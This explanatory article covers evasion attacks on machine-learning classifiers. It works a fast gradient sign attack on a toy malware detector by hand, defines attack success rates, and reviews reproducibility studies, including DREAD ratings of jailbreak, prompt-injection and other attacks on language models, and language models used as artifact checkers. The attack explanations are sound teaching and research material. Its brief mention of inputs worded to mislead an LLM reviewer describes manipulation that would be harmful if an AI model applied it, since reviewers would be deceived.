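# Evasion attacks on machine-learning classifiers and the reproducibility of their reported success rates

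## How evasion attacks work and how their success is counted

An evasion attack is a change to an input, made at test time, that causes a trained classifier to misclassify it. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by what they show or files into malicious and harmless. Its developers choose a formula for sorting inputs that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers from labelled examples. An evasion attacker does not change the parameters or the training data. Tampering with the training data is a separate class of attack, called poisoning.

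Malware is the usual example from security. An attacker can pad a malicious PDF with objects found mostly in harmless PDFs until a filter passes it. In image recognition, the attacker changes pixel values by amounts that people hardly notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used such changes to make AlexNet, an image-recognition network, label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich".

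Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli) traces them to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters with a few well-chosen changes to the wording. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) extended the attacks to nonlinear classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues independently found that they also worked on deep image networks and coined the term "adversarial examples".

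Papers tend to summarize an attack with one percentage, the attack success rate, and other researchers who run the same attack often get a different one. Sometimes the two teams really disagree about how well the attack works, but quite often they have used different denominators or allowed the attacker to change the input by different amounts. This matters outside research because the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, as Cinà, Pintor and colleagues point out in *Evaluating the Evaluators*. That requirement now applies from 2 December 2027 to some of these systems and from 2 August 2028 to the rest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

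### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters to reduce a loss L, a number that is small when the classifier gives the correct label y a high score and large when it does not. It does this using the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes that each give the rate at which L rises as one parameter increases slightly. An attacker computes the slopes for the input instead, one per pixel or feature, and changes the input to increase L.

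For a classifier f, an input x with d features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a change δ, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. The subscript p sets how the change is measured. Under ℓ∞, the size of δ is the largest change to any single feature; under ℓ₂, it is the straight-line length of δ; under ℓ₁, it is the sum of the absolute changes; and under ℓ₀, it is the number of features changed. A budget of 0.1 under ℓ∞ lets the attacker change every pixel of an image by up to a tenth of its range. The same budget under ℓ₂ is a far tighter limit, so readers need to know which distance was used to interpret a budget.

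Attacks that solve this problem are fixed-budget attacks. Minimum-norm attacks turn it round and look for the smallest change that works at all:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this second way, using ℓ₂ as the distance. Their attack was targeted, meaning that it sought a particular wrong label; an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. For each input, a fixed-budget attack reports whether it succeeded within that budget, while a minimum-norm attack reports a distance, which readers can compare with any budget to see whether the attack would have succeeded.

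The two forms suit different purposes. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to know how unstable deep networks are, so the smallest change was the right thing to measure. But Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as close to the original as possible. An attacker trying to get malware past a filter has no reason to stop at the boundary, since slightly adjusting the filter's threshold would catch the file again. The attacker instead uses the whole budget to make the classifier confidently wrong.

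In their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that used counts of keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object tends to corrupt a PDF, while adding one is easy, so they allowed only additions and measured the change by the number of keywords added. Malware attacks in general must also keep the changed program harmful, which complicates them. Against a linear detector, 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough. Neural networks looked much safer at first, largely because the attack's search stopped after a few steps. The search tries to lower the detector's score, which was nearly flat for most malicious files. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, which got the search moving again.

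Neither problem has a formula for its exact solution when the classifier is a neural network, so attackers use search procedures, which can miss adversarial examples. Finding one proves that it exists for that input, but a failed search can mean either that none exists within the budget or that the search was too weak, and one cannot determine which from the failure alone.

### The fast gradient sign method, by hand

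The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, approximated the loss by a straight line around the input and asked which change within an ℓ∞ budget raises that line most. The answer is to move every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

A small linear classifier shows the step at work. Take a toy malware detector with four features between 0 and 1, which computes the score

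z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.5

and flags a file when z is above zero. A malicious file with features (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) scores 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the detector catches it. The usual loss for a malicious input in this kind of model (logistic regression) is ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which comes to 0.37. Its gradient with respect to the features is the list of weights (2, −1, 3, −2) multiplied by −1/(1 + eᶻ), here −0.31, so the slopes are (−0.62, 0.31, −0.93, 0.62). The method discards their sizes and keeps the signs: down, up, down, up.

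With ε = 0.15, the new features are (0.45, 0.55, 0.35, 0.65). The new score is 0.9 − 0.55 + 1.05 − 1.3 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the file passes. The loss rises to 0.91.

The score fell by 1.2, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.15 × 8. The same sum gives the answer to the minimum-norm problem for this file. The attacker has to lower the score by 0.8, and 0.8/8 = 0.1, so any ℓ∞ budget above 0.1 is enough. The attacker also has to choose the direction well, because only two of the sixteen ways to move each of the four features up or down by 0.15 get the file through.

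In a linear model with n features and an average absolute weight m, the same step moves the score by εmn. Many tiny changes can therefore add up to a large change in the score, and images have many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images with 784 pixels each. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after one step at ε = 0.25. This ε would be large for colour photographs, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

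The single step is exactly the worst change within the budget for a linear classifier. A straight line only approximates how a neural network behaves, so the step may overshoot or go in a poor direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and pulling the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region. PGD usually causes more misclassifications within the same budget, so the success rate of "a gradient attack at ε = 0.15" depends on which attack was used.

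### What the attacker can see

The calculation above needed the detector's weights. An attacker who can read the model's parameters and gradients has white-box access. An attacker with black-box access sees at most the model's outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that black-box access covers quite different situations, because the attacker may get probabilities or only the winning label, and may have a limited number of queries. Biggio and Roli add a middle category, gray-box, for attackers who know the features and the type of model but not its parameters. They also doubt that a true zero-knowledge attack exists. Anyone attacking a malware detector has to know at least whether it analyzes the program as it runs, because inserting code that never executes would not affect that analysis.

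An attacker without the target model's parameters can train a surrogate model, compute adversarial examples on it, and try them on the target. Biggio and colleagues trained a surrogate on only 100 PDF files, labelled by querying the detector under attack, and evaded the detector only slightly less often than with full knowledge of it. The gap can be much wider elsewhere. Success rates with full knowledge (white-box) and without it (black-box) therefore measure different things, even for the same model and the same budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests for defences, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

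### One run, two success rates

Suppose a researcher attacks 1,000 images. The classifier classifies 800 of them correctly before the attack and 400 after it. The 200 it misclassified before the attack are still misclassified afterward. What is the attack success rate?

If every wrong answer counts, it is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. If only newly wrong answers count, it is 400 out of the 800 images that the classifier had right to begin with, or 50%. Both figures appear in the literature under the same name. Write xᵢ′ for the attacked version of input xᵢ, N for the number of inputs, and 1{…} for a quantity that is 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Then:

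success rate over all inputs = Σ 1{f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ} / N

success rate over initially correct inputs = Σ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢ′) ≠ yᵢ} / Σ 1{f(xᵢ) = yᵢ}

robust accuracy = Σ 1{f(xᵢ′) = yᵢ} / N

Robust accuracy in the example is 40%. It always divides by all inputs, so it is simply 100% minus the first success rate.

Cinà and colleagues divide successes by all inputs, as do *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). Other papers divide only by the inputs the classifier got right before the attack: *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023), which took its measures from earlier work of that kind, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026). The argument for this is that an attack deserves no credit for mistakes the classifier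 was already making. *RobustBlack* (2024) does the same because the models it compares differ in clean accuracy, which is accuracy without any attack, and robust accuracy mixes those differences with actual resistance to the attack.

When a paper gives the clean accuracy A, a reader can convert one rate into the other, provided that the attack leaves the initially wrong inputs wrong:

success rate over all inputs = 1 − A × (1 − success rate over initially correct inputs)

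For the example this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The formula also shows that the choice of count matters most for weak attacks. An attack that always fools the classifier scores 100% on both counts. An attack that has no effect scores 0% over correctly classified inputs, but over all inputs it scores the classifier's ordinary error rate. The document classifiers in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* had clean accuracies between 86.1% and 90.8%, so an attack with no effect on the least accurate of them would have a "success rate" of 13.9% over all inputs.

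Other variants are harder to convert. Carlini and colleagues mention papers that count an adversarial example as a success whenever the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original, even if that original answer was wrong. Some of the 200 misread images would then count too, but the two accuracies are not enough to calculate how many. *SAIPAS* (2025), on attacks against radar target recognition, computes the rate for each class and averages the classes. If an attack succeeds on 90 of 100 images of one vehicle and 10 of 900 images of another, the pooled rate is 10% and the class average is about 46%. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* also reports a stricter measure, which counts only successes that a separate detector of altered images misses. If the detector misses a quarter of the successful altered images, a 60% rate falls to 15%.

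For malware and spam filters, the natural measure is the escape rate, the share of malicious inputs that the detector lets through after the attacker modifies them. It should be reported with the share of harmless files wrongly flagged, because a detector that flags almost every file has a low escape rate but is useless. Biggio and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, then counted the malicious files it missed.

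### From one budget to a curve

All these rates hold for one budget. A fuller description plots robust accuracy against ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build the curve from a minimum-norm attack. Let dᵢ be the smallest change that fooled the classifier on input i, with dᵢ = 0 if it was already wrong. The robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that needed more than that:

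ρ(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1{dᵢ > ε}

The accuracy curve starts at the clean accuracy when ε = 0 and cannot rise as ε increases. Researchers using a fixed-budget attack have to rerun it at several budgets to plot the same curve.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, did this for a small network that classifies MNIST digits. They intended the study for teaching, and its simplicity makes it a convenient example. The table gives the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD and under the fast gradient sign method.

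| ε (ℓ∞) | PGD | Fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.05 | 93.90% | 95.03% |
| 0.10 | 75.14% | 84.62% |
| 0.15 | 32.47% | 60.20% |
| 0.20 | 6.02% | 27.89% |
| 0.30 | 0.41% | 1.72% |

At ε = 0.05 or 0.30 the two attacks have similar success rates. At 0.15 the success rate over all inputs is 39.8% for the single-step attack and 67.5% for PGD. Counting only the images that the network initially classified correctly lowers the PGD figure slightly, to about 67.1%, because the network is nearly perfect before the attack. A paper could truthfully report that this network resists PGD or that PGD defeats it, depending on which value of ε it used.

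Some papers report the median distance instead of a success rate. If the median is taken over all inputs, it is the budget at which the curve drops below one half. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses accuracy at a chosen budget for ℓ∞ attacks and median distance for the others. Neither summary shows the shape of the curve, which can matter when ranking models because two curves may cross. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked defences from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores each model at one fixed budget per distance. When they varied the ℓ₂ budget on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, 17 defences moved by at least five places.

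A measured curve also errs only by overstating robust accuracy. True robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no successful change exists within the budget, and *RobustBlack* notes that computing it exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead measure the share for which their attack found no such change. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes this estimate as an upper bound, because someone may yet find a stronger attack. In the table, the true robust accuracy at ε = 0.15 is at most 32.47%. The 60.20% from the single-step attack is also a correct upper bound, but it is less informative because it is higher.

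### Sampling error

Attacks can be slow, so many researchers run them on a sample of the test set. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* used 1,000 images. A rate p that comes from n randomly chosen inputs has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and about 95% of such samples land within roughly two standard errors of the true rate. At a rate of 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 inputs and 1.6 points for 1,000. The 95% margins are then about ±10 and ±3 points. For rates near 90% they shrink to about ±6 and ±2. The n in the formula is the denominator of the rate, so the 50% in the example above rests on 800 images and carries a margin of ±3.5.

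When two runs use separately drawn inputs, the difference between their success rates carries the sampling uncertainty of both. If the rates are near 50%, they can easily differ by 14 points by chance with 100 inputs per run, or by a little over 4 points with 1,000. So if one team reports 50% and another reports 60%, each on 100 images, their results do not conflict. Comparisons on the same images are more precise because both runs include the same easy and hard cases.

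Many attacks also start from a random point, which adds a little noise. Hummel and colleagues repeated PGD at ε = 0.15 from five random starts and got accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. The formula gives a standard error of 0.47 points for MNIST's 10,000 test images, which is several times larger. A small spread over random starts is good evidence that the attack code gives consistent results, but not that another set of images would give a similar accuracy. It is even weaker evidence about how a better attack would do, because testing more inputs doesn't correct for a search that keeps missing adversarial examples.

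### Reproduction, replication and new conditions

A result is reproduced when a new team gets it with the original authors' code and data, and replicated when a new team gets it with its own code, data or materials. A result that has been both reproduced and replicated may still not hold for other models or under other conditions.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, uses nearly the same vocabulary. It calls a result reproducible when a different team obtains it with the authors' own artifacts, such as code and data, and replicable when a different team obtains it with artifacts that team developed entirely independently. This definition of replication is stricter than the one above, under which a team that rewrites the attack but uses the authors' trained model has still attempted a replication.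 ACM calls a result repeatable when the original team obtains it again. ACM swapped the meanings of reproducibility and replicability in 2020, so an earlier paper may use each word for what the other means now.

The MNIST study shows how closely results should agree in each kind of check. Hummel and colleagues fixed their random seeds, so anyone who runs their notebooks should get 32.47% at ε = 0.15 or something very close to it, and a result of 40% would point to a fault somewhere. A second team that trains its own network and writes its own PGD should expect a wider spread, because its network will have different parameters and its code may use a different step size or number of steps, as versions of the same attack in different software libraries do. If that team gets 40%, it has to rule out these differences, a different denominator and sampling error before it can call the original figure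 wrong. If it attacks a network trained to resist PGD and gets 90%, the result applies to that network and is not evidence against the original figure.

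## Reproducibility scores: ratings by judgement and tests of published code

A reproducibility score rates how easily other people can obtain a published result again. Some assessors read a description of an attack and judge how hard it would be to repeat. Others download the published code, run it and compare the output with the paper. Judging is quick and works even for attacks without published code, but only running the code produces a new measurement of the attack. Doing this for a large set of papers can take years of work.

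### DREAD and the ratings of 56 attacks

DREAD is a risk model that Microsoft developed for ranking security threats. An assessor rates each threat from 1 to 10 on five factors, whose initials form the name: damage potential, reproducibility (how easy the attack is to reproduce), exploitability (how easy the weakness is to exploit), affected users and discoverability (how easy the weakness is to find). The DREAD score is the average of the five ratings. A score below 4 is low, a score from 4 to just under 7 is medium, and a score of 7 or more is high.

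In this model, a highly reproducible attack is more dangerous because anyone can repeat it. A researcher checking a reported success rate wants to know whether other laboratories get the same rate. If an attack works on 30% of inputs and every laboratory that tries it gets 30%, the result is perfectly reproducible in the scientific sense, but a security analyst might still give the attack a middling score because it usually fails.

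Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied DREAD and three other rating systems to 56 attacks on large language models, eight from each of seven classes. The classes are evasion, poisoning, white-box jailbreaks, black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and model inference. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Prompt injection inserts the attacker's instructions into material the model is processing. Model extraction recovers a model's functions or the data inside it, and model inference determines whether a particular text was in the training data.

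Mansour Bahar and Wazan estimated that rating all this by hand could take experts months or years, so they had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI do it. Each model independently scored every factor. The two authors then averaged the three scores, rounded to the nearest whole number and reviewed the models' reasoning. For example, BERT-Attack, which uses the language model BERT to find word changes that mislead another model, received 8 each for damage, reproducibility, exploitability and affected users, and 5 for discoverability, for an average of 7.4.

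The table gives only the reproducibility scores. The variation is the standard deviation divided by the average. The last column gives the variation recalculated from the eight scores.

| Attack class | Reproducibility scores | Average | Variation, as reported | Variation, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 7, 9, 8, 8, 9, 8, 8, 8 | 8.1 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Prompt injection | 9, 8, 9, 8, 9, 8, 6, 6 | 7.9 | 21.1% | 14.8% |
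| Black-box jailbreaks | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 6, 8, 7 | 7.6 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| White-box jailbreaks | 9, 6, 7, 6, 9, 8, 6, 9 | 7.5 | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning | 8, 6, 8, 6, 7, 9, 8, 8 | 7.5 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Model extraction | 8, 9, 8, 8, 5, 7, 6, 7 | 7.25 | 15.0% | 16.5% |
| Model inference | 9, 8, 5, 6, 8, 7, 7, 8 | 7.25 | 15.0% | 16.5% |

Evasion attacks score highest, 0.9 points above model extraction and model inference, but this does not necessarily show that they are the most reproducible class.

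### Whether the class averages really differ

With only eight scores per class, a gap of 0.9 could arise by chance. A permutation test checks this by pooling the eight evasion scores and the eight extraction scores, then dividing them into two groups of eight in every possible way. Of the 12,870 possible divisions, 2,232 produce a gap at least as large as the real one, in either direction. That is 17%, well above the 5% that researchers usually take as the limit for calling a difference significant. Model inference has the same eight scores as extraction in a different order, so its result is identical.

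Even the 17% figure makes the gap look more significant than it is, because evasion and extraction are the extremes of seven classes, and the largest of many gaps tends to look impressive. Comparing all seven classes at once avoids this problem. Differences between the class averages account for about 7% of the variation in the 56 scores. Randomly assigning the scores to seven groups of eight would give about 11% on average, so the classes differ slightly less than random groups would.

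This doesn't show that all seven classes are equally easy to reproduce, because a real difference of half a point would be hard to detect with so few attacks. The test also treats the eight attacks as a random draw from their class, whereas Mansour Bahar and Wazan favoured recent attacks and ones demonstrated in practice.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan examined whether existing rating systems suit attacks on language models. They concluded that these systems are mostly unsuitable because the scores are too similar to rank the attacks. All 56 reproducibility scores lie between 5 and 9, and 35 are 8 or 9. Reproducibility was still the DREAD factor they found most promising, since it varied more than the other four in some classes. They do not claim that evasion is significantly more reproducible.

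They report the widest spread for prompt injection (21.06%) and white-box jailbreaks (17.64%), and infer that an attack's complexity strongly affects how easy it is to reproduce. They argue that black-box jailbreaks and evasion attacks vary less because these are generally easier to execute.

The prompt-injection figure, however, does not follow from the scores. The eight scores have a standard deviation of 1.17, which is 14.8% of their average, but Mansour Bahar and Wazan report a standard deviation of 1.66. The unrounded value is 1.166, so they may have dropped a digit in copying. Their figures for extraction and inference are slightly too low. After these corrections, prompt injection has the fourth-largest spread of the seven classes, and white-box jailbreaks are the only complex class that still has a wide spread. The spreads for black-box jailbreaks and evasion remain low. But a narrow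 spread only means that the raters gave similar scores within a class, which they would also do if every attack in it were equally hard. The discussion also mistakenly describes prompt injection as harder to reproduce than jailbreaks, although prompt injection has the higher average score.

### What the ratings seem to follow

Public code appears to matter more to an attack's reproducibility score than the attack's class does. In a subset of 42 of the 56 attacks, the 26 that Mansour Bahar and Wazan list as open source average 8.2 for reproducibility, and the other 16 average 6.5. This 1.7-point gap is about twice the largest gap between classes. In prompt injection, the two attacks without open code both scored 6, and the other six scored 8 or 9.

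When the three models rated how far one jailbreak had been put into practice, GPT-4o answered that no proof of concept existed because the code was not public. Llama and Perplexity AI answered that the paper was detailed enough for someone to rebuild the attack with some effort. Both answers are reasonable guesses about how much work it would take to repeat the attack, but they don't indicate what success rate a repeat would give.

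Public code may also explain part of evasion's lead. Seven of the eight evasion attacks date from 2018 to 2021, while all but one of the attacks in the other six classes date from 2022 or later. There has been more time to add older attacks to public code and shared toolkits, and more text about them has been available for training language models. This explanation is tentative because the effects of an attack's age and class cannot be separated in these ratings.

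The rating process also adds noise. GPT-4o first gave a white-box jailbreak 8 for discoverability because it interpreted the factor as how well researchers know about the threat. It lowered the score to 5 after the two authors explained the term. Under another rating system, GPT-4o gave two attacks identical scores, then changed several of them when the authors asked for distinct ones. GPT-4o rated the exploitability of one black-box jailbreak 6, while the other models rated it 8. These examples concern other factors, but the reproducibility scores come from the same procedure. A two-point disagreement between raters is large compared with a 0.9-point gap between classes.

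Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method against human judgement by having the models rate nine known software vulnerabilities that analysts had already rated under two other systems, CVSS and SSVC. The ratings matched on every factor for seven of the nine under CVSS but for only one under SSVC, though three quarters of the individual SSVC values agreed. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attributed the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original assessments. The check did not include DREAD, so it is unknown how close the reproducibility scores are to those human experts would have given. Mansour Bahar and Wazan note that DREAD is known for scores that vary from one human assessor to the next, which would make such a comparison hard to interpret.

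The evasion score is also narrower than its label suggests, because all eight attacks change text. HotFlip flips letters, PWWS swaps words for synonyms, VIPER replaces letters with symbols, and a fourth attack imitates typing errors. The other four decide what to alter by using a prepared list of word changes (CheckList), gradients (GBDA) or a language model (BERT-Attack and TF-Attack). Their combined average of 8.1 is not evidence about attacks that alter images, malware or road signs.

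Nobody ran any of the 56 attacks for the rating. A rater who reads that a text attack succeeds 90% of the time cannot tell whether success was defined generously, and success rates for some text attacks fell sharply once other researchers required the altered text to keep its meaning. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest that future rating systems include success rates, but note that these are difficult to measure. DREAD's reproducibility factor is best read as an opinion about how hard it would be for an attacker to repeat the attack from public information.

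### Tests of published code

Conferences use artifact evaluation to check whether a result can be reproduced. Authors submit their code, data and instructions, and volunteer reviewers try them out. The reviewers can award badges, in increasing order of difficulty, for code that is available, code that runs, and code that produces the claimed results.

Olszewski and colleagues (2023) took a large set of published papers through the same steps. They examined 744 papers on machine learning in security from four leading conferences (USENIX Security, ACM CCS, IEEE S&P and NDSS), covering the years 2013 to 2022. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, put the effort at more than eight person-years, which works out at over two working days per paper. They summarize the results as follows:

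- 298 of the 744 papers, or 40%, came with artifacts.
- About 57% of those artifacts included setup instructions.
- Olszewski and colleagues got 46% of the artifacts to run, or about 137.
- 20% of the code they tested gave the same results as the paper.

Like many attack success rates, the last percentage has an unclear denominator. If "tested" means every artifact that Olszewski and colleagues tried, 20% is about 60 papers, or 8% of the original 744. If it means only the code that ran, 20% is about 27 papers, or 4%.

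The remaining results may still be correct. Most of the 744 papers dropped out because there was no code to try. Someone who wrote new code might get the same results, which would count as a replication, but the study was not designed to test this. Some of the code that failed to run may have worked on the computers where it was written. Only code that ran and gave different numbers is direct evidence of a discrepancy, and even then the cause can be small, such as an unrecorded random seed or a newer version of a dataset.

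The 20% figure covers papers on machine learning in security generally, including some that build detectors without attacking them, so it is not a reproducibility rate for evasion attacks. All the papers come from security conferences, while much of the research on image attacks appears at machine-learning conferences. The study does show how many papers have code online that does not reproduce the published number.

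Some reviews record only whether code exists. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source framework for testing robustness and reviews nine sources on how to evaluate it. One column of the review marks code availability, with a tick for eight sources and a sign for partial availability for the ninth. The ninth source, by Song and colleagues, studies a quick measure that estimates robustness without running an attack. Talluri attributes its lower mark to the partial code and to the omission of details that a second team would need, such as how to choose the network layer from which the measure is computed.

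Eight out of nine is far above the 40% that Olszewski and colleagues found, but Talluri picked well-known work on evaluation, including a public leaderboard and a software toolkit, which almost always comes with released code. A tick in this column also covers only availability, the first of the three badges. Olszewski and colleagues could run fewer than half of the artifacts they found, so availability alone is weak evidence that results can be reproduced. Talluri also notes that researchers assume, but rarely check, that the trained models on a leaderboard match the code published for them. When they do not match, later studies can build on the wrong model without anyone noticing.

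### An attempt to rerun robustness code

*Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (Moulton, McCully and Hastings, 2024) describes in detail a failed attempt to rerun VeriGauge, a toolkit that accompanies a 2023 survey of certified robustness by Li, Xie and Li. Certification methods try to prove that no change within the perturbation budget can alter the classifier's answer for a given input. Valid certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, unlike attacks, which give an upper bound.

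Moulton and colleagues began with a modern graphics card, an RTX 4090, and a current version of Linux. Several packages that VeriGauge relies on were outdated or missing from the usual download sites, so the team had to find copies by hand. One package contained a Python 2 print command and would not install under Python 3 until they corrected it. VeriGauge also needed a 1.x version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and those versions do not run on Python 3.8 or later, so the team installed Python 3.7 alongside the system's own version.

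VeriGauge still could not use the graphics card, because the software for the new card did not support such old code. The team learned that the original tests on MNIST had used a GTX 1080, so they found an older computer with that card and set it up from scratch. The program then ran out of memory. Raising its limit from 8 to 16 gigabytes was not enough, so they added 64 gigabytes of disk space as overflow. The program got further, but failed when it tried to allocate 18.5 gigabytes on a graphics card that had 8.

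They eventually got 16 of the original tests to run "more or less successfully", and looked more closely at the first one that worked, which used a seven-layer network on MNIST. The table compares the published accuracies with theirs. The last column gives the standard error each figure would have if the rerun had used 100 images.

| Model | Original | Rerun | Difference (points) | Standard error for 100 images (points) |
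|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.05% | 95% | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| Adv1 | 98.00% | 98% | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Cadv1 | 96.89% | 96% | 0.89 | 1.7 |
| Adv3 | 83.27% | 78% | 5.27 | 3.7 |
| Cadv3 | 35.87% | 28% | 7.87 | 4.8 |

Moulton and colleagues call some of these differences "quite profound" and blame the original study for them. They report the last difference as a relative difference of 21.94%, which makes it look larger than the absolute difference of 7.87 points.

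Sampling error is the simplest explanation of the discrepancies and could account for all of them. Moulton and colleagues do not give the number of images in their run, but every rerun figure is a whole percentage, as it would be with 100 images. With a sample of that size, none of the five differences reaches two standard errors. The original figures go to two decimal places, as they would if they came from all 10,000 MNIST test images. Rerunning the same models on the full test set would show whether the small sample caused the discrepancies.

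The comparison also has limited relevance to attacks, because all five figures come from the part of the original benchmark that lists clean accuracy, meaning accuracy without any attack. The labels Adv and Cadv appear to refer to how the models were trained. Moulton and colleagues take the gaps for Adv3 and Cadv3 as a hint that such models may be vulnerable to stronger attacks, but a difference in clean accuracy is not evidence of that.

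The case study is good evidence that the software had become very hard to run only about a year after the survey appeared, but weak evidence that the survey's numbers were wrong. To make software easier to run, the team mainly recommends that authors publish a container, a package that contains the code and the exact versions of everything it needs. The team also wants better instructions, since a container preserves the software but does not explain what the experiment was meant to do. A container would have prevented most of the version conflicts, though not the shortage of memory.

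### When the numbers match but the experiment is flawed

Code that runs and gives the published result can still mislead, because it repeats any mistake in the experiment. Arp and colleagues listed ten common pitfalls in security research that uses machine learning, and recorded which of them occur in each of 30 papers. Heye and colleagues describe three of these pitfalls. In sampling bias, the data do not represent the situation in which people will use the system. In the base rate fallacy, the evaluation does not account for how rare attacks are in reality. Lab-only evaluations take place in an artificial setting, without the variety of a real network or opponents who adapt.

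Rerunning a paper's code on its original data does not reveal the base rate fallacy. Suppose a malware detector catches 99% of malicious files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half malware, 99% of its alarms are correct. In an office where 100 files in 100,000 are malicious, it catches 99 of them but also raises 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. A rerun on the original test set would still give 99%, and the paper could receive a reproducibility badge for that result.

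Flaws in a detector's training data can make an evasion attack seem more effective than it is. If the harmless files in a dataset come from one source and the malicious files from another, a detector can learn to recognize the source. An attacker then needs only to imitate superficial traits of the harmless source. The attack's escape rate may be perfectly reproducible on that dataset but much lower against a detector trained on better data. Heye and colleagues note that artifact evaluation usually misses this problem because it concentrates on rerunning the code.

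### Language models as artifact checkers

Eight person-years is more than most conferences can ask of volunteers. Heye and colleagues tested whether language models could take over part of the work, using a toolkit with three stages called RATE, PREPARE and ASSESS. The stages range from ratings based only on reading to tests that run the code.

RATE scores a paper and its instructions without running anything. To build the scale, Heye and colleagues give a language model a set of sample texts, each one twice. One prompt describes a paper that is easy to reproduce, and the other a paper that is difficult to reproduce. Each time they record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, or vector, and then they compute the difference between the two. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the direction in which these differences vary most. Call that direction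 c. A new paper's score s is the length of its own vector v along c:

s = v · c / ‖c‖

This is still a judgement from text, like the DREAD ratings, but Heye and colleagues could compare it with Olszewski and colleagues' records of what happened when people tried the code. They report a recall of almost 95% and suggest that conferences could use the score to discard irreproducible submissions automatically. Recall here would be the share of reproducible papers that RATE keeps. High recall alone does not justify discarding papers, since a method that keeps every paper has a recall of 100% and saves no work.

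PREPARE tries to run the artifact. A language model receives the paper, the code and the instructions, and types commands into an isolated container. It reads the error messages and tries to fix whatever went wrong, much as Moulton and colleagues did by hand, until the code runs or it has no more fixes to try. In the tests it succeeded with 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run, so a failure is not a sign that the code is broken. Its log of commands and errors can still save a human reviewer some trial and error. A success is more informative, but it shows only that the code runs, and someone still has to compare the output with the paper.

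ASSESS checks papers for the pitfalls described by Arp and colleagues. It works like RATE, but with a separate direction for each pitfall, and a classifier turns the resulting scores into a list of likely problems. Heye and colleagues report an F₁ score above 92% for seven common pitfalls. F₁ is high only when a method finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. However, the labelled data consist of only 30 papers, so a pitfall that occurs in half of them gives the method only 15 examples. Results on new papers could be quite different.

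With its stages combined, the toolkit correctly classified more than 72% of papers as reproducible or not. How good that result is depends on the mix of papers, as it did for the detector's 99%. A program that rejects every paper would be right 80% of the time if only one paper in five were reproducible, but 50% of the time if the set were evenly split, in which case 72% would be an improvement.

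Automatic ratings could also change the instructions being rated, because authors who know that a language model will read them have a reason to write for the model. Clearer wording can raise a text-based score without making the code any more likely to run. According to Heye and colleagues, researchers who study language models as peer reviewers already count adversarial inputs among the problems to solve before such tools are widely used. A paper worded so that an irreproducible result passes as reproducible would be an adversarial example. Heye and colleagues intend their toolkit to support human reviewers, who would still make the final decision about a badge.

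## Gradient attacks on images: the same attack run from different code

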